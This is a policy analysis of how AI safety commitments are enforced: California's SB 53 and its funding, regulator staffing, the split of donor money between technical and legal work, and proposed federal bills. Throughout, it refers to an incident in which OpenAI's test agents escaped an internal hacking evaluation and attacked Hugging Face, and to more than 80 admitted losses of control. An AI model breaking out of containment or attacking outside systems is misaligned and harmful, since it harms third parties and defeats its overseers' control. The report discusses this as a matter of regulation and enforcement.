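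On 29 August the committee voted 11–1 to advance SB 53 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*) and held SB 69, for which LegiScan's *CA SB69* lists no later action. SB 53 then passed without an appropriation of its own, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. If SB 69 had passed with the money, its first full year of funding would have begun on 1 July 2026, days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

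Lawmakers can still pay for a statute through the annual budget. The California Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved money for the Department of Justice to work on AB 853, a law about identifying AI-generated content. It is not publicly clear how much, if anything, the department has received for SB 53.

California also has little money to spare. The Legislative Analyst's Office warned in *The 2026‑27 Budget* (2026) that several years of deficits had left the state with "no capacity for new ongoing commitments". But $2 million would be only about 0.3 per cent of the $691 million the governor proposed for the department's legal services. In May the department asked for another $4.1 million to hire 16 people for antitrust cases, because federal enforcement had fallen (Eichelberger, 2026). A deficit therefore does not stop the state from considering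 new enforcement work it thinks is urgent.

Supervising AI companies more closely than SB 53 does would cost much more. In January 2026, California's Legislative Analyst's Office and finance director estimated that a ballot measure to create an AI safety commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which companies would have paid through fees and penalties. The commission's staff would have reviewed companies' safety plans, carried out audits and sometimes delayed more capable models.

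#### Government pay

The FTC's 2027 budget request includes $282.2 million to pay 1,183 staff, or about $239,000 each including benefits. The main federal pay scale tops out at a little under $200,000. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. An engineer able to judge the quality of a loss-of-control test might have to give up most of their income to work for a regulator.

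Slow recruitment adds to the problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. If nobody left, that would have made at least 160, but the Commission's later count was only "more than 140". Some experts will accept lower pay for work they consider important, and the office's safety unit hired Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and RAND, as its first member of staff. But a regulator probably cannot rely on finding dozens of experts who will accept lower pay, especially at short notice after an incident.

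#### Penalties that go elsewhere

An agency that wins a large penalty usually cannot spend it. In 2025 Amazon agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement with the FTC over its Prime subscriptions. The $1 billion civil penalty, more than two and a half times the FTC's 2026 budget, went to the US Treasury, and the other $1.5 billion was for refunds to customers. The European Commission's fines likewise go to the EU's general budget.

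This arrangement makes sense because an agency funded by its own penalties might pursue the companies most likely to pay and neglect dangerous conduct that is harder to prove. The disadvantage is that the penalties collected in one year do not pay for more investigators in the next.

California is a partial exception because money from its consumer-protection cases can help pay for later ones through an Unfair Competition Law Fund. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 468 (Becker)* (2025) lists that fund as one source of money for enforcing another AI bill, and reports a Department of Justice estimate that enforcement would cost $600,000 a year or less. A large penalty against OpenAI could therefore help the state bring further cases, but the money would arrive only after the state had won or settled.

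#### Changing priorities

In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, the FTC requested $383.6 million, a cut of $42.1 million, and Congress gave it that amount. For 2027, the agency has requested $43.1 million more. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that expensive lawsuits and the need to hire lawyers, economists and paralegals justified the increase.

If the FTC had more money, it would not necessarily spend it on AI safety. Its stated priorities include what it calls "Big Tech censorship", harm to children online and health claims about treatments for gender dysphoria. Its AI cases mainly concern fraud and false advertising. In one, a company called Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, but independent testing found it was 53 per cent accurate. The FTC could bring the same kind of case against a developer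 that exaggerated its safety testing, if its leaders chose to.

The administration wants to cut NIST's budget by more than half while more than doubling CAISI's. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. But CAISI's new work would include promoting the adoption of American AI abroad. Of the extra money, $5 million would go towards publishing evaluations of frontier models and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". A later administration could keep the staff but give them quite different work.

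### What capacity means in California's case against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's complaint names Rob Bonta and eight of his staff lawyers. The SB 53 estimate also had eight posts, but those included support staff. The lawyers may have other cases, and colleagues not named in the complaint may be helping them.

Bonta's office filed the suit on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face and 48 days after the subpoena of 29 September. That is quick for a new kind of case. The EU AI Office has many more AI specialists and sent its first formal requests for information five weeks before that subpoena, but it had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. It has to apply a new law with a disputed exemption for research, while California could use familiar statutes. Staff numbers are therefore probably not the largest influence on speed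 at this stage.

An enforcement body's staff and budget matter more once it has to establish what happened. The complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's subpoenas, while the company's spokesperson told Boone that it would continue "to share information". Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can publish a great deal and still withhold the records an investigator needs. A prosecutor without technical staff would struggle to tell which records were missing.

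Suppose OpenAI handed over its records of the 80 or more losses of control it has admitted, and one investigator needed two weeks to study each. That investigator would need at least 160 weeks, and a team of eight with no other cases would need at least 20. The two-week figure is invented and may be too low for an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face.

Suing before finishing the investigation may have been a sensible way to use a small team. In a lawsuit, the state can demand documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath, and a judge can punish the company for refusing. But the state still needs people who can read the documents. Even if OpenAI cooperated fully, it could send millions of pages of agent logs, which could overwhelm eight lawyers.

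### Whether a few cases are enough

A small office can influence companies it never sues by choosing its cases well. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and their lawyers will study any judgment against a competitor. If a court decided what counts as complying with a framework under SB 53, every large developer would have to consider the ruling before its next release.

The FTC already works this way. In its 2025 fiscal year, it filed 40 complaints in federal court, which is few for an agency that supervises most of the US economy. It also reviewed more than 360 matters to check that companies and individuals were obeying earlier orders, so a case can lead to years of supervision. Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement may also deter other companies from making subscriptions hard to cancel.

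A leading case could also reduce the penalty needed to deter the next company. In the earlier invented example, if a clear judgment raised the chance of proof from 0.5 to 0.8, the penalty needed would fall from about $333 million to $208 million.

That argument is weaker for breaches that nobody sees. If the chance of detection is 0.01, the sanction would still have to exceed $6 billion after the same judgment. Hugging Face was a victim and raised the alarm, but a quietly skipped test may have no victim to do so. After a famous lawsuit over a public accident, other companies may learn mainly to avoid public accidents.

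A well-chosen case can also occupy a small office for years. The FTC sued Amazon over Prime in June 2023 and settled more than two years later, days into the trial. The FTC had hundreds of other staff, so it could pursue other companies in the meantime. If California's team spent two years on OpenAI, it might have nobody free to investigate another developer.

SB 53's low penalties give a small office another reason to bring consumer-protection claims instead of SB 53 claims. The maximum penalty for one violation would equal half of what the Department of Justice expected to spend on the law each year.

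Eight lawyers may therefore be enough to bring one important case against a company whose breach is already public. Finding secret breaches would take engineers who can examine models and logs before an accident. The SB 53 estimate provided for IT specialists and outside consultants but no dedicated team of AI engineers.

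## How research and charitable money divides between technical and legal work

Donors pay for some of the work that public enforcement bodies lack the staff to do, such as lawsuits, research on liability and help for whistleblowers. Published figures support campaigners' frequent claim that this legal work gets far less money than technical research, but the exact gap is uncertain because few funders count legal work separately.

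The split between technical and legal funding depends heavily on what counts as legal work. Advising governments and campaigning for new statutes are policy work, which attracts a good deal of money. Legal work means drafting contract clauses, bringing lawsuits, studying liability and helping people enforce existing law.

### Counts of grants and staff

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The publication gives no figure for legal work. Of the four recent AI grants it describes, three went to technical or mathematical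 research and one to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. The largest was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will study how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend.

Outside estimates of a donor's spending can differ widely from the donor's own. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which Stephen McAleese compiled mainly from public grant databases, lists $63.6 million for Coefficient's 2024 grants, well under half of the donor's figure. McAleese was counting research on risks from advanced AI, a narrower category than the donor's, and some grants never appear in the public database.

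For the field as a whole, the 2026 digest *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives 2025 figures for six funders totaling $541 million. Using Coefficient's own total instead of the digest's estimate lowers that to $492 million. The digest's forecast for 2026 is about $1.8 billion from nine funders. Some money passes through two funders and is counted twice in these totals.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, names nearly all its recipients, so its grants are easier to sort by type of work. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends $34.33 million in grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) attributes about $29.4 million of that to AI, after checking each recipient's website. A rough sorting by main activity gives this division:

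| Type of AI work | Amount | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and campaigning | $9.4 million | 32% | AI Policy Institute, a RAND policy centre |
| Technical research | $6.4 million | 22% | FAR AI, Palisade Research |
| Legal work | $0.25 million | 0.9% | LASST, Legal Safety Lab |
| Support for whistleblowers | $0.25 million | 0.9% | OAISIS |
| Everything else | $13.1 million | 45% | Training, forecasting, journalism, mixed work |

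The table lists 15 recipients as policy groups and 13 as technical ones, though several could reasonably be classified differently. Encode and the Secure AI Project, for example, work on legislation but also do some legal work. Counting both as legal groups would raise the legal share to about 4 per cent. Policy groups still received more funding than technical ones in this round, so the shortage is specific to legal work.

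The number of people working in the field has changed similarly. McAleese estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. He listed organisations and estimated how many staff each has. The non-technical list has 45 organisations with 489 staff, but it groups policy, governance and advocacy together and does not count lawyers separately.

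### An estimate for legal work

No funder publishes a total for legal work, so the best available method is to add up the budgets of the groups that do it. The largest such group with a public tax record is the Institute for Law & AI, a research group that files as Legal Priorities Inc. According to ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc*, the institute spent $2.06 million in 2024, 84 per cent more than in 2023, and ended the year with net assets of $6.02 million.

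LASST, which is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, is much smaller. Lucido's *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and* lists income of $756,000 and expenses of zero for 2024. The zero must be a gap in the data, because the same entry shows that LASST paid an executive $30,000.

The estimate below is for spending in 2025, in millions of dollars:

| Group | Low | Best guess | High | How the three figures arise |
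|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Law & AI | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.0 | No growth; growth of 84% again; spends all its reserves |
| LASST | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | Half, all or twice its 2024 income |
| Legal Safety Lab and OAISIS | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | One, two or four times their 2025 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Everyone else | 0 | 5.3 | 17.8 | Nothing, the same as the groups above, or twice as much |
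| **Total** | **2.9** | **10.6** | **26.7** | |

The best guess of $10.6 million is about 2 per cent of the 2025 funding total. The share ranges from 0.5 per cent (the low estimate divided by the larger total) to 5.4 per cent (the high estimate divided by the smaller total). Most of the uncertainty comes from the last row, which is a guess about university lawyers, watchdogs and groups that do legal work on the side.

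The estimate would be lower if it counted only lawsuits and enforcement, because the Institute for Law & AI mostly does research and advises policymakers. It would also be lower without LASST's biosafety work, which LASST says has included organising court briefs by virologists in litigation over the origins of COVID-19. Counting income instead of spending would raise the estimate, because the institute received $7.7 million in contributions in 2024, more than three times what it spent.

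Even the high figure is small compared with individual technical programmes. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* records a 2025 call for technical proposals with a budget of about $40 million. Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be untrustworthy, is to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years, or about $35 million a year.

LASST's *Lawyer* (2026) advertises a salary of $150,000 to $180,000, and McAleese's rule of thumb is that an employee costs an organisation about twice their salary. At twice the midpoint, or $330,000 each, the estimated $10.6 million would pay for about 32 people, with a range of 9 to 81 based on the range of the funding estimate. McAleese counted roughly 600 people in technical work.

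Legal campaigns in other fields are much larger. Earthjustice's *Financial Statements* show that this one environmental charity spent $90.8 million on litigation in its 2025 financial year, more than eight times the best guess for spending on all legal work on AI safety.

### Safety research that developers pay for themselves

Most counts of AI safety funding leave out company spending, which would widen the gap between technical and legal work further. In a 2023 overview, McAleese estimated that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture together spent $32 million a year on safety research, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied each safety team's assumed size, between 5 and 40 people, by its typical salary, then doubled the result to cover other costs. He thought the total was probably too low because it allowed little for computing power.

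That figure is now far out of date. Judging by the size of OpenAI's stock awards, a safety researcher at a leading developer might cost $2 million a year in total, so 100 of them would cost $200 million. The developers do not publish comparable totals, and it is hard to decide what to count as safety spending because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

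Developers also spend heavily on lawyers, some to help them comply with the law and others to defend them against the states and non-profits trying to enforce the developers' promises. Counting this money as "legal work on AI safety" would make enforcement look much better funded than it is.

### Money that grant counts miss

Much litigation does not depend on charitable grants. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October share outside lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix report that a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over children's data in the same week. Two private law firms are working with LASST on the four non-profits' suit against five developers. One of the plaintiffs in that suit, Public Citizen, is a general consumer group whose budget would not appear in a list of AI safety grants.

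Many US injury lawyers work for a contingency fee, a share of the money their client wins. If a family won $30 million over a death, a lawyer on a one-third fee would earn $10 million. The same lawyer would earn nothing for obtaining an injunction that made a developer contain its test agents, because an injunction awards no money. Contingency fees can therefore fund lawsuits by people whom ChatGPT has harmed, but they are little use for enforcing a promise before anyone gets hurt.

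Courts sometimes order the losing side to pay a public-interest group's lawyers. These awards brought Earthjustice $5.8 million in its 2025 financial year, about 6 per cent of what it spent on litigation. AI groups will probably depend on donors even more, because only the state can sue for a penalty under SB 53. Plaintiffs can still need money when a lawyer works for a contingency fee. *Litigate for impact* is an appeal on behalf of someone planning to sue over the conduct of an AI laboratory's leader. The plaintiff already had a lawyer willing to work on contingency, but the appeal still listed funding as one of two main obstacles.

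The grant counts also leave out political spending, much of which opposes new rules. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. That is about 12 times the best guess for spending on legal work. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports new rules in February 2026. This money may affect which laws there are to enforce, though it doesn't pay for enforcing existing ones.

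### Why legal work gets so little

#### Explanations with some evidence

Commercial interests explain AI companies' own spending well. A developer gains from research that makes its model more reliable and has no reason to finance a lawsuit against itself. The industry's joint AI Safety Fund sought proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, testing AI agents and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million, whose projects include monitoring agents for deceptive plans.

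It is less clear that commercial interests influence independent donors. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and Moskovitz also invested, so a successful case against the company could cost either of them money. But Tallinn's fund supported LASST, which is now among the lawyers suing Anthropic. The grant came before the suit, so it does not show that he would have funded the case.

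The evidence points more to a shortage of suitable people than to a shortage of money. The Institute for Law & AI received far more in 2024 than it spent, and it ended the year with enough reserves to cover almost three years of spending at the same rate. It may have been saving a multi-year grant, but it does not appear to have been about to run out of money. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the managers of the new grant fund argue more broadly that AI safety lacks organisations able to use new money.

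The United States has more than a million lawyers, so the shortage must be of those who understand AI and will accept a charity's salary. Large US law firms paid fourth-year lawyers about $310,000 in 2025, nearly twice LASST's advertised rate. Technical charities also face this problem when they compete with OpenAI for staff, and Coefficient encourages its grantees to raise salaries. Donors could likewise encourage higher salaries for lawyers.

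Litigation is also risky and can take years, so it is a poor fit for some funders that make small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant, about $43,000, would pay a LASST lawyer's salary for about three months. The fund's successor expects most of its grants to be below $150,000.

A defendant can also subpoena a small group, which then has to spend time it can hardly spare on answering. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, the three-person group, and asked for all his private communications about SB 53. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his suit against OpenAI. Calvin called the subpoena intimidation, while OpenAI said it had legitimate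 questions about who was funding its critics.

Delay may matter even more to donors who expect very powerful AI soon. Coefficient says its forecasts have shortened and it is planning for AI that could transform society within the next few years. A court judgment in 2030 might come too late. But basic research can take just as long, so delay alone does not favour technical work.

#### Explanations that are mostly conjecture

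The main donors' technical backgrounds, which some people blame for the split between technical and legal funding, may affect which projects they notice but do not seem to have made them hostile to law. Moskovitz and Tallinn both made their money in software, and none of the nine grant evaluators whom Tallinn's fund named in 2025 is known mainly as a lawyer. But Tallinn lists liability laws among his priorities, and a barrister, Natalie Cargill, founded Longview Philanthropy, the second-largest funder in the digest. Coefficient also invited proposals on AI law in a call that closed in January 2026, according to *Request for Proposals*.

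Technical results may also be easier to measure. A researcher can rerun an experiment, whereas a legal group often cannot prove that it changed a company's behaviour. LASST says its coalition helped persuade OpenAI to keep its non-profit in control. Two attorneys general, Musk and many former employees were also putting pressure on the company, so a donor would struggle to judge how much LASST contributed. This is a plausible reason to hesitate over funding legal work, but there is little evidence that it decided where the money went.

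Limits on lobbying by US charities explain very little of the division between technical and legal funding. Under the usual formula, a charity that spends $2 million a year may spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying. Lawsuits and court briefs generally do not count toward that limit. Donors can also give to a separate lobbying organisation if they forgo the tax deduction. In 2025, Tallinn's fund recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety's political arm and $289,000 for the charity itself.

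Finally, donors may think that enforcement is the state's job. Governments can issue subpoenas and seek penalties that no charity could. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reports that 42 attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI by June. Repeating their work would be wasteful for a charity.

Charities can still help attorneys general. LASST requests public records, tracks relevant cases and brings evidence to them. It also uncovered xAI's change of corporate status, which contradicted what the company had told at least one court. An understaffed prosecutor could use this research, so the state's role does not justify giving legal groups so little funding.

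### Whether the imbalance is a mistake

The best reason to spend more on technical work is that a rule cannot require a safeguard nobody has invented. A court could have ordered OpenAI to develop a robust test for long-range autonomy, but the court could not have developed the test itself. Even perfect enforcement of a promise to control a very capable model will not keep it under control if nobody knows how to do so.

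Technical research also provides evidence for lawsuits. LASST's complaint draws on technical reports by OpenAI and METR, and Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the money counted as technical therefore already supports enforcement. Technical research costs more than legal work because it needs computing power, so there is no reason to expect an equal split.

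The argument for giving legal work a larger share of the money is that companies leave known safeguards unused when nothing compels them to act. Most companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments showed no evidence of the model-weight protections that others had documented, though some may have kept theirs private. In a clearer example, OpenAI allegedly restarted its hacking tests two days after taking a compromised tool offline. Keeping the tests off until staff understood what had happened would have required no new research.

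Better research alone cannot solve that kind of problem, because a company that profits from skipping a cheap precaution may skip a better one too. Funding legal work without research would also be a mistake, because if nobody could measure whether a model was dangerous, lawyers would spend the money arguing about vague promises.

Legal work receives so much less money than technical work that a small shift in funding could greatly expand it. One per cent of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026 is about $10 million, which roughly equals the best guess for current legal spending and so would double it. Losing that amount would have little effect on technical research. The present division is right only if the last $10 million of technical grants does more good than doubling the legal effort would, which seems unlikely while so few people are doing legal work.

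Two problems limit how quickly donors could correct this. A sudden increase in funding might encourage weak cases, and a badly chosen case could set a precedent that protects every developer. Existing groups may also be unable to hire fast enough. Donors could reduce both problems by promising support for several years and by training lawyers before they have a case to bring.

Funders could also pay engineers to work with lawyers. A team of five who could read agent logs for courts, regulators and non-profits would cost $1.65 million a year at $330,000 each, less than a twentieth of what Redwood is due to receive annually.

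## Proposals for making safety commitments binding

More lawyers and engineers could improve enforcement of existing laws, but no US law yet requires a developer to pass a safety test before releasing a model. Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would let the federal government block a dangerous model: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. The table compares them with other tools that a legislature could add to almost any AI law.

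| Proposal | What the developer must do | Who enforces it | How breaches come to light | Sanction | Who pays for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Submit to evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department | Independent verifiers | Government can block a dangerous model | Probably developers |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Commerce Department | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | Probably developers |
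| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Meet government standards before internal or external deployment | Commerce Department, and injured third parties | Government evaluators inside the company; incident reports | Civil penalties, blocked release, emergency halt, damages | Taxpayers, unless Congress adds a fee |
| Turnover-based penalty | Follow the statute | Regulator or prosecutor | Audits, reports, whistleblowers | A share of yearly revenue | Usually taxpayers |
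| Private right of action | Follow the statute | Private plaintiffs | Plaintiffs' research and court disclosure | Damages or an injunction | Plaintiffs and their lawyers |
| Security posted in advance | Deposit money before release | Regulator or trustee | Audits | Loss of the deposit | Developer |
| Licensed private regulators | Buy oversight from a licensed firm | The firm, under government supervision | The firm's inspections | Loss of certification | Developer |
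| Industry fees | Pay a yearly charge | Regulator | Better-staffed inspections | Whatever the statute provides | Developers |
| Conditional commitment | Keep a promise once rivals accept it | Neutral verifier or government | Inspection of every member | Penalty for the member that cheats | Members |
| International agreement | Obey national rules that carry it out | Each government | National reports, inspections, possibly chips | Mostly diplomatic pressure | Governments |

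### The three federal bills

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's bill grew out of the draft Great American AI Act, which she released in June with Republican Jay Obernolte. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the draft would have required leading developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits twice a year. It would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of the override of state laws.

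In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the oversight provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with a developer's size, including audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

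The revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three. Developers would have to let outsiders evaluate their models, but without binding standards, a poor result might have consequences only if the government considered the model dangerous enough to block.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Under the act, a developer would need approval before each release, so the government could refuse a model that had missed a test rather than having to discover the breach later and sue.

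The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable when a model took unintended actions against third parties. This liability could help a company in Hugging Face's position, which has to prove under California's computer-crime law that somebody knew about the intrusion.

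The draft would also let CAISI, the federal testing centre that currently cannot punish anyone, regulate how fast companies advance. CAISI could require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs says the aim is that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise".

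Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, but the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the Act. If the next Congress passed it on 1 July 2027, most of its duties would begin in January 2029.

On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House Accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass an earlier bill, his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made safety reviews mandatory. He asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate never voted on the bill itself, and Warner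 said he would keep pushing it. Earlier that month, the Senate had blocked a similar request from a Republican, John Kennedy, for a separate "kill switch" bill (The Express Tribune (2026), *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*).

Longer negotiations also stalled. Senators had discussed a draft that included a duty of care, a federal power to block unsafe models and a clause overriding state laws, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) doubted that a bipartisan bill would appear before the November election. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of Congress in January,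 which may help the new bills, but Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Approval before release

CSIS notes that OpenAI once advocated licensing powerful models, before most legislators settled on published safety frameworks.

Requiring approval makes an unapproved release easy to detect, because anyone can see that a model is on sale. The chance of catching one is close to 1, compared with the 0.3 assumed earlier for a skipped test. The developer also has a reason to supply evidence quickly, since it earns nothing from the model until the regulator is satisfied. It could still submit false results, so the regulator would need to rerun some of the tests.

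The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a gate would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with releases. If six developers each submitted four models a year, and eight people spent six weeks on each model, the work would occupy about 25 full-time staff, fewer than the 34 new AI posts in CAISI's budget request. If every developer also needed approval for monthly updates, reviews of the same size would take about 75 people.

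Legislators would have to decide what happens when the regulator misses its deadline for reviewing a model. Approving the model by default would let companies avoid a full review whenever the regulator is short of staff, but refusing it by default would block models for the same reason. A better rule might allow one short extension and then require the regulator to justify any further delay to a court.

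A licence for public release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. The SAFE AI Act's checks before internal deployment come closer to covering such a case. But those checks could also be dangerous, since the regulator might have to run the same kind of hacking test. The regulator would need rules for containing a model during the tests as well as criteria for passing them.

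Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a much narrower power to block models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could act only if a catastrophe on the scale defined in SB 53 was foreseeable and imminent, and if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, but not for a favourable result.

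*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Hashim's main objection is to the word "imminent". A test might show that a model could help to build a weapon without showing that anyone was about to use it, and thousands of people might already have the model by the time the threat was imminent. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June.

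### Penalties that grow with the company

SB 53's fixed penalty loses its force as a developer grows, while a percentage of turnover keeps pace. Let f be the fine as a share of yearly revenue and g the gain from a breach as a share of the same revenue. Without reputation, the earlier deterrence condition becomes

p × q × f > g

In the earlier invented example, a breach has a 0.3 chance of being detected and, once detected, a 0.5 chance of being proved. With those chances, a fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue, the maximum for model developers in the EU, deters a breach worth up to 0.45 per cent of revenue, or about a day and a half of revenue. Deterring a breach worth a week of revenue would take a fine of nearly 13 per cent. If better inspections raised the chances to 0.6 and 0.8, a fine of 4 per cent would deter the same breach.

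Revenue is also a poor basis for fining some developers. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product on sale. With no revenue, a fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be zero. A statute could instead set the maximum fine at the highest of a fixed sum, a share of revenue and a share of the company's spending on computing power. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, so courts would still consider whether the amount was grossly disproportionate to the offence.

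### Money posted in advance

A company can fight a fine for years or go bankrupt before paying it. A financial security requirement avoids both problems by making the developer deposit money, or buy a guarantee from a bank or insurer, before it releases a model. The law would specify which breaches make the developer forfeit the money. A developer could lose its deposit for skipping a test even if nobody was harmed, whereas ordinary liability insurance pays out only for harm.

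The deposit for the hypothetical breach worth $50 million would have to be about $334 million. If borrowing that sum cost 5 per cent a year and the deposit earned 4 per cent, an honest developer would pay a net $3.3 million a year. A large company could easily afford this, but it would be a serious obstacle for a small one.

Evidence for requiring bonds comes from the oil and gas industry. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made producers post a bond or other security against the cost of cleaning up their wells. Some small producers left the industry, those that stayed had better environmental records, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms that were already cleaner. A bond requirement might likewise push out AI developers that could never pay for the damage they risked. But no one knows what an escaped AI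 model would cost, whereas oil spills are visible and engineers know what it costs to plug an abandoned well. No one could afford a deposit large enough to cover an AI catastrophe.

The money also has to be secured in advance. Several US states let big coal companies meet a similar requirement with little more than evidence of their financial health. Three of the largest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

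### Letting private people sue

SB 53 leaves its penalties to a single office, which may be too busy or unwilling to seek them. A private right of action would let others sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat floated a draft in October 2026 that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages.

A statute would have to let people sue over the breach itself to enforce a safety commitment before an accident, as the Clean Water Act does for illegal pollution. Under that law, a citizen who notifies the polluter and the government can sue after 60 days for an injunction and for penalties that go to the US Treasury. The court can make the polluter pay the citizen's legal fees.

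Federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury even when Congress has created a right to sue, and the Supreme Court applied that rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). Someone who swims in a polluted river can usually show an injury, but someone who merely learns that a developer skipped a test probably can't. A possible way around this is a qui tam suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that such a person can rely on the government's injury, so an OpenAI engineer could bring a case that an understaffed prosecutor had missed. However, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that this kind of suit unconstitutionally gives executive power to private people.

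Private enforcement is risky because damages for small violations can add up to enormous sums. Illinois allows people to claim at least $1,000 when a company collects their fingerprints or face scans without consent. Facebook had to pay $650 million under the law, which probably made other technology companies take notice. But in 2023 the state's Supreme Court counted each scan as a separate violation, and the hamburger chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints. Legislators changed the counting rule the next year. Legislators drafting an AI statute should specify from the start whether an untested model counts as one violation or one for every customer.

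### Private regulators with a government licence

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a different way to supply expertise. The government would set a target, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and license private firms to meet it. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. The firms would write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find cheaper ways to meet the target. A firm whose clients missed the target would lose its licence.

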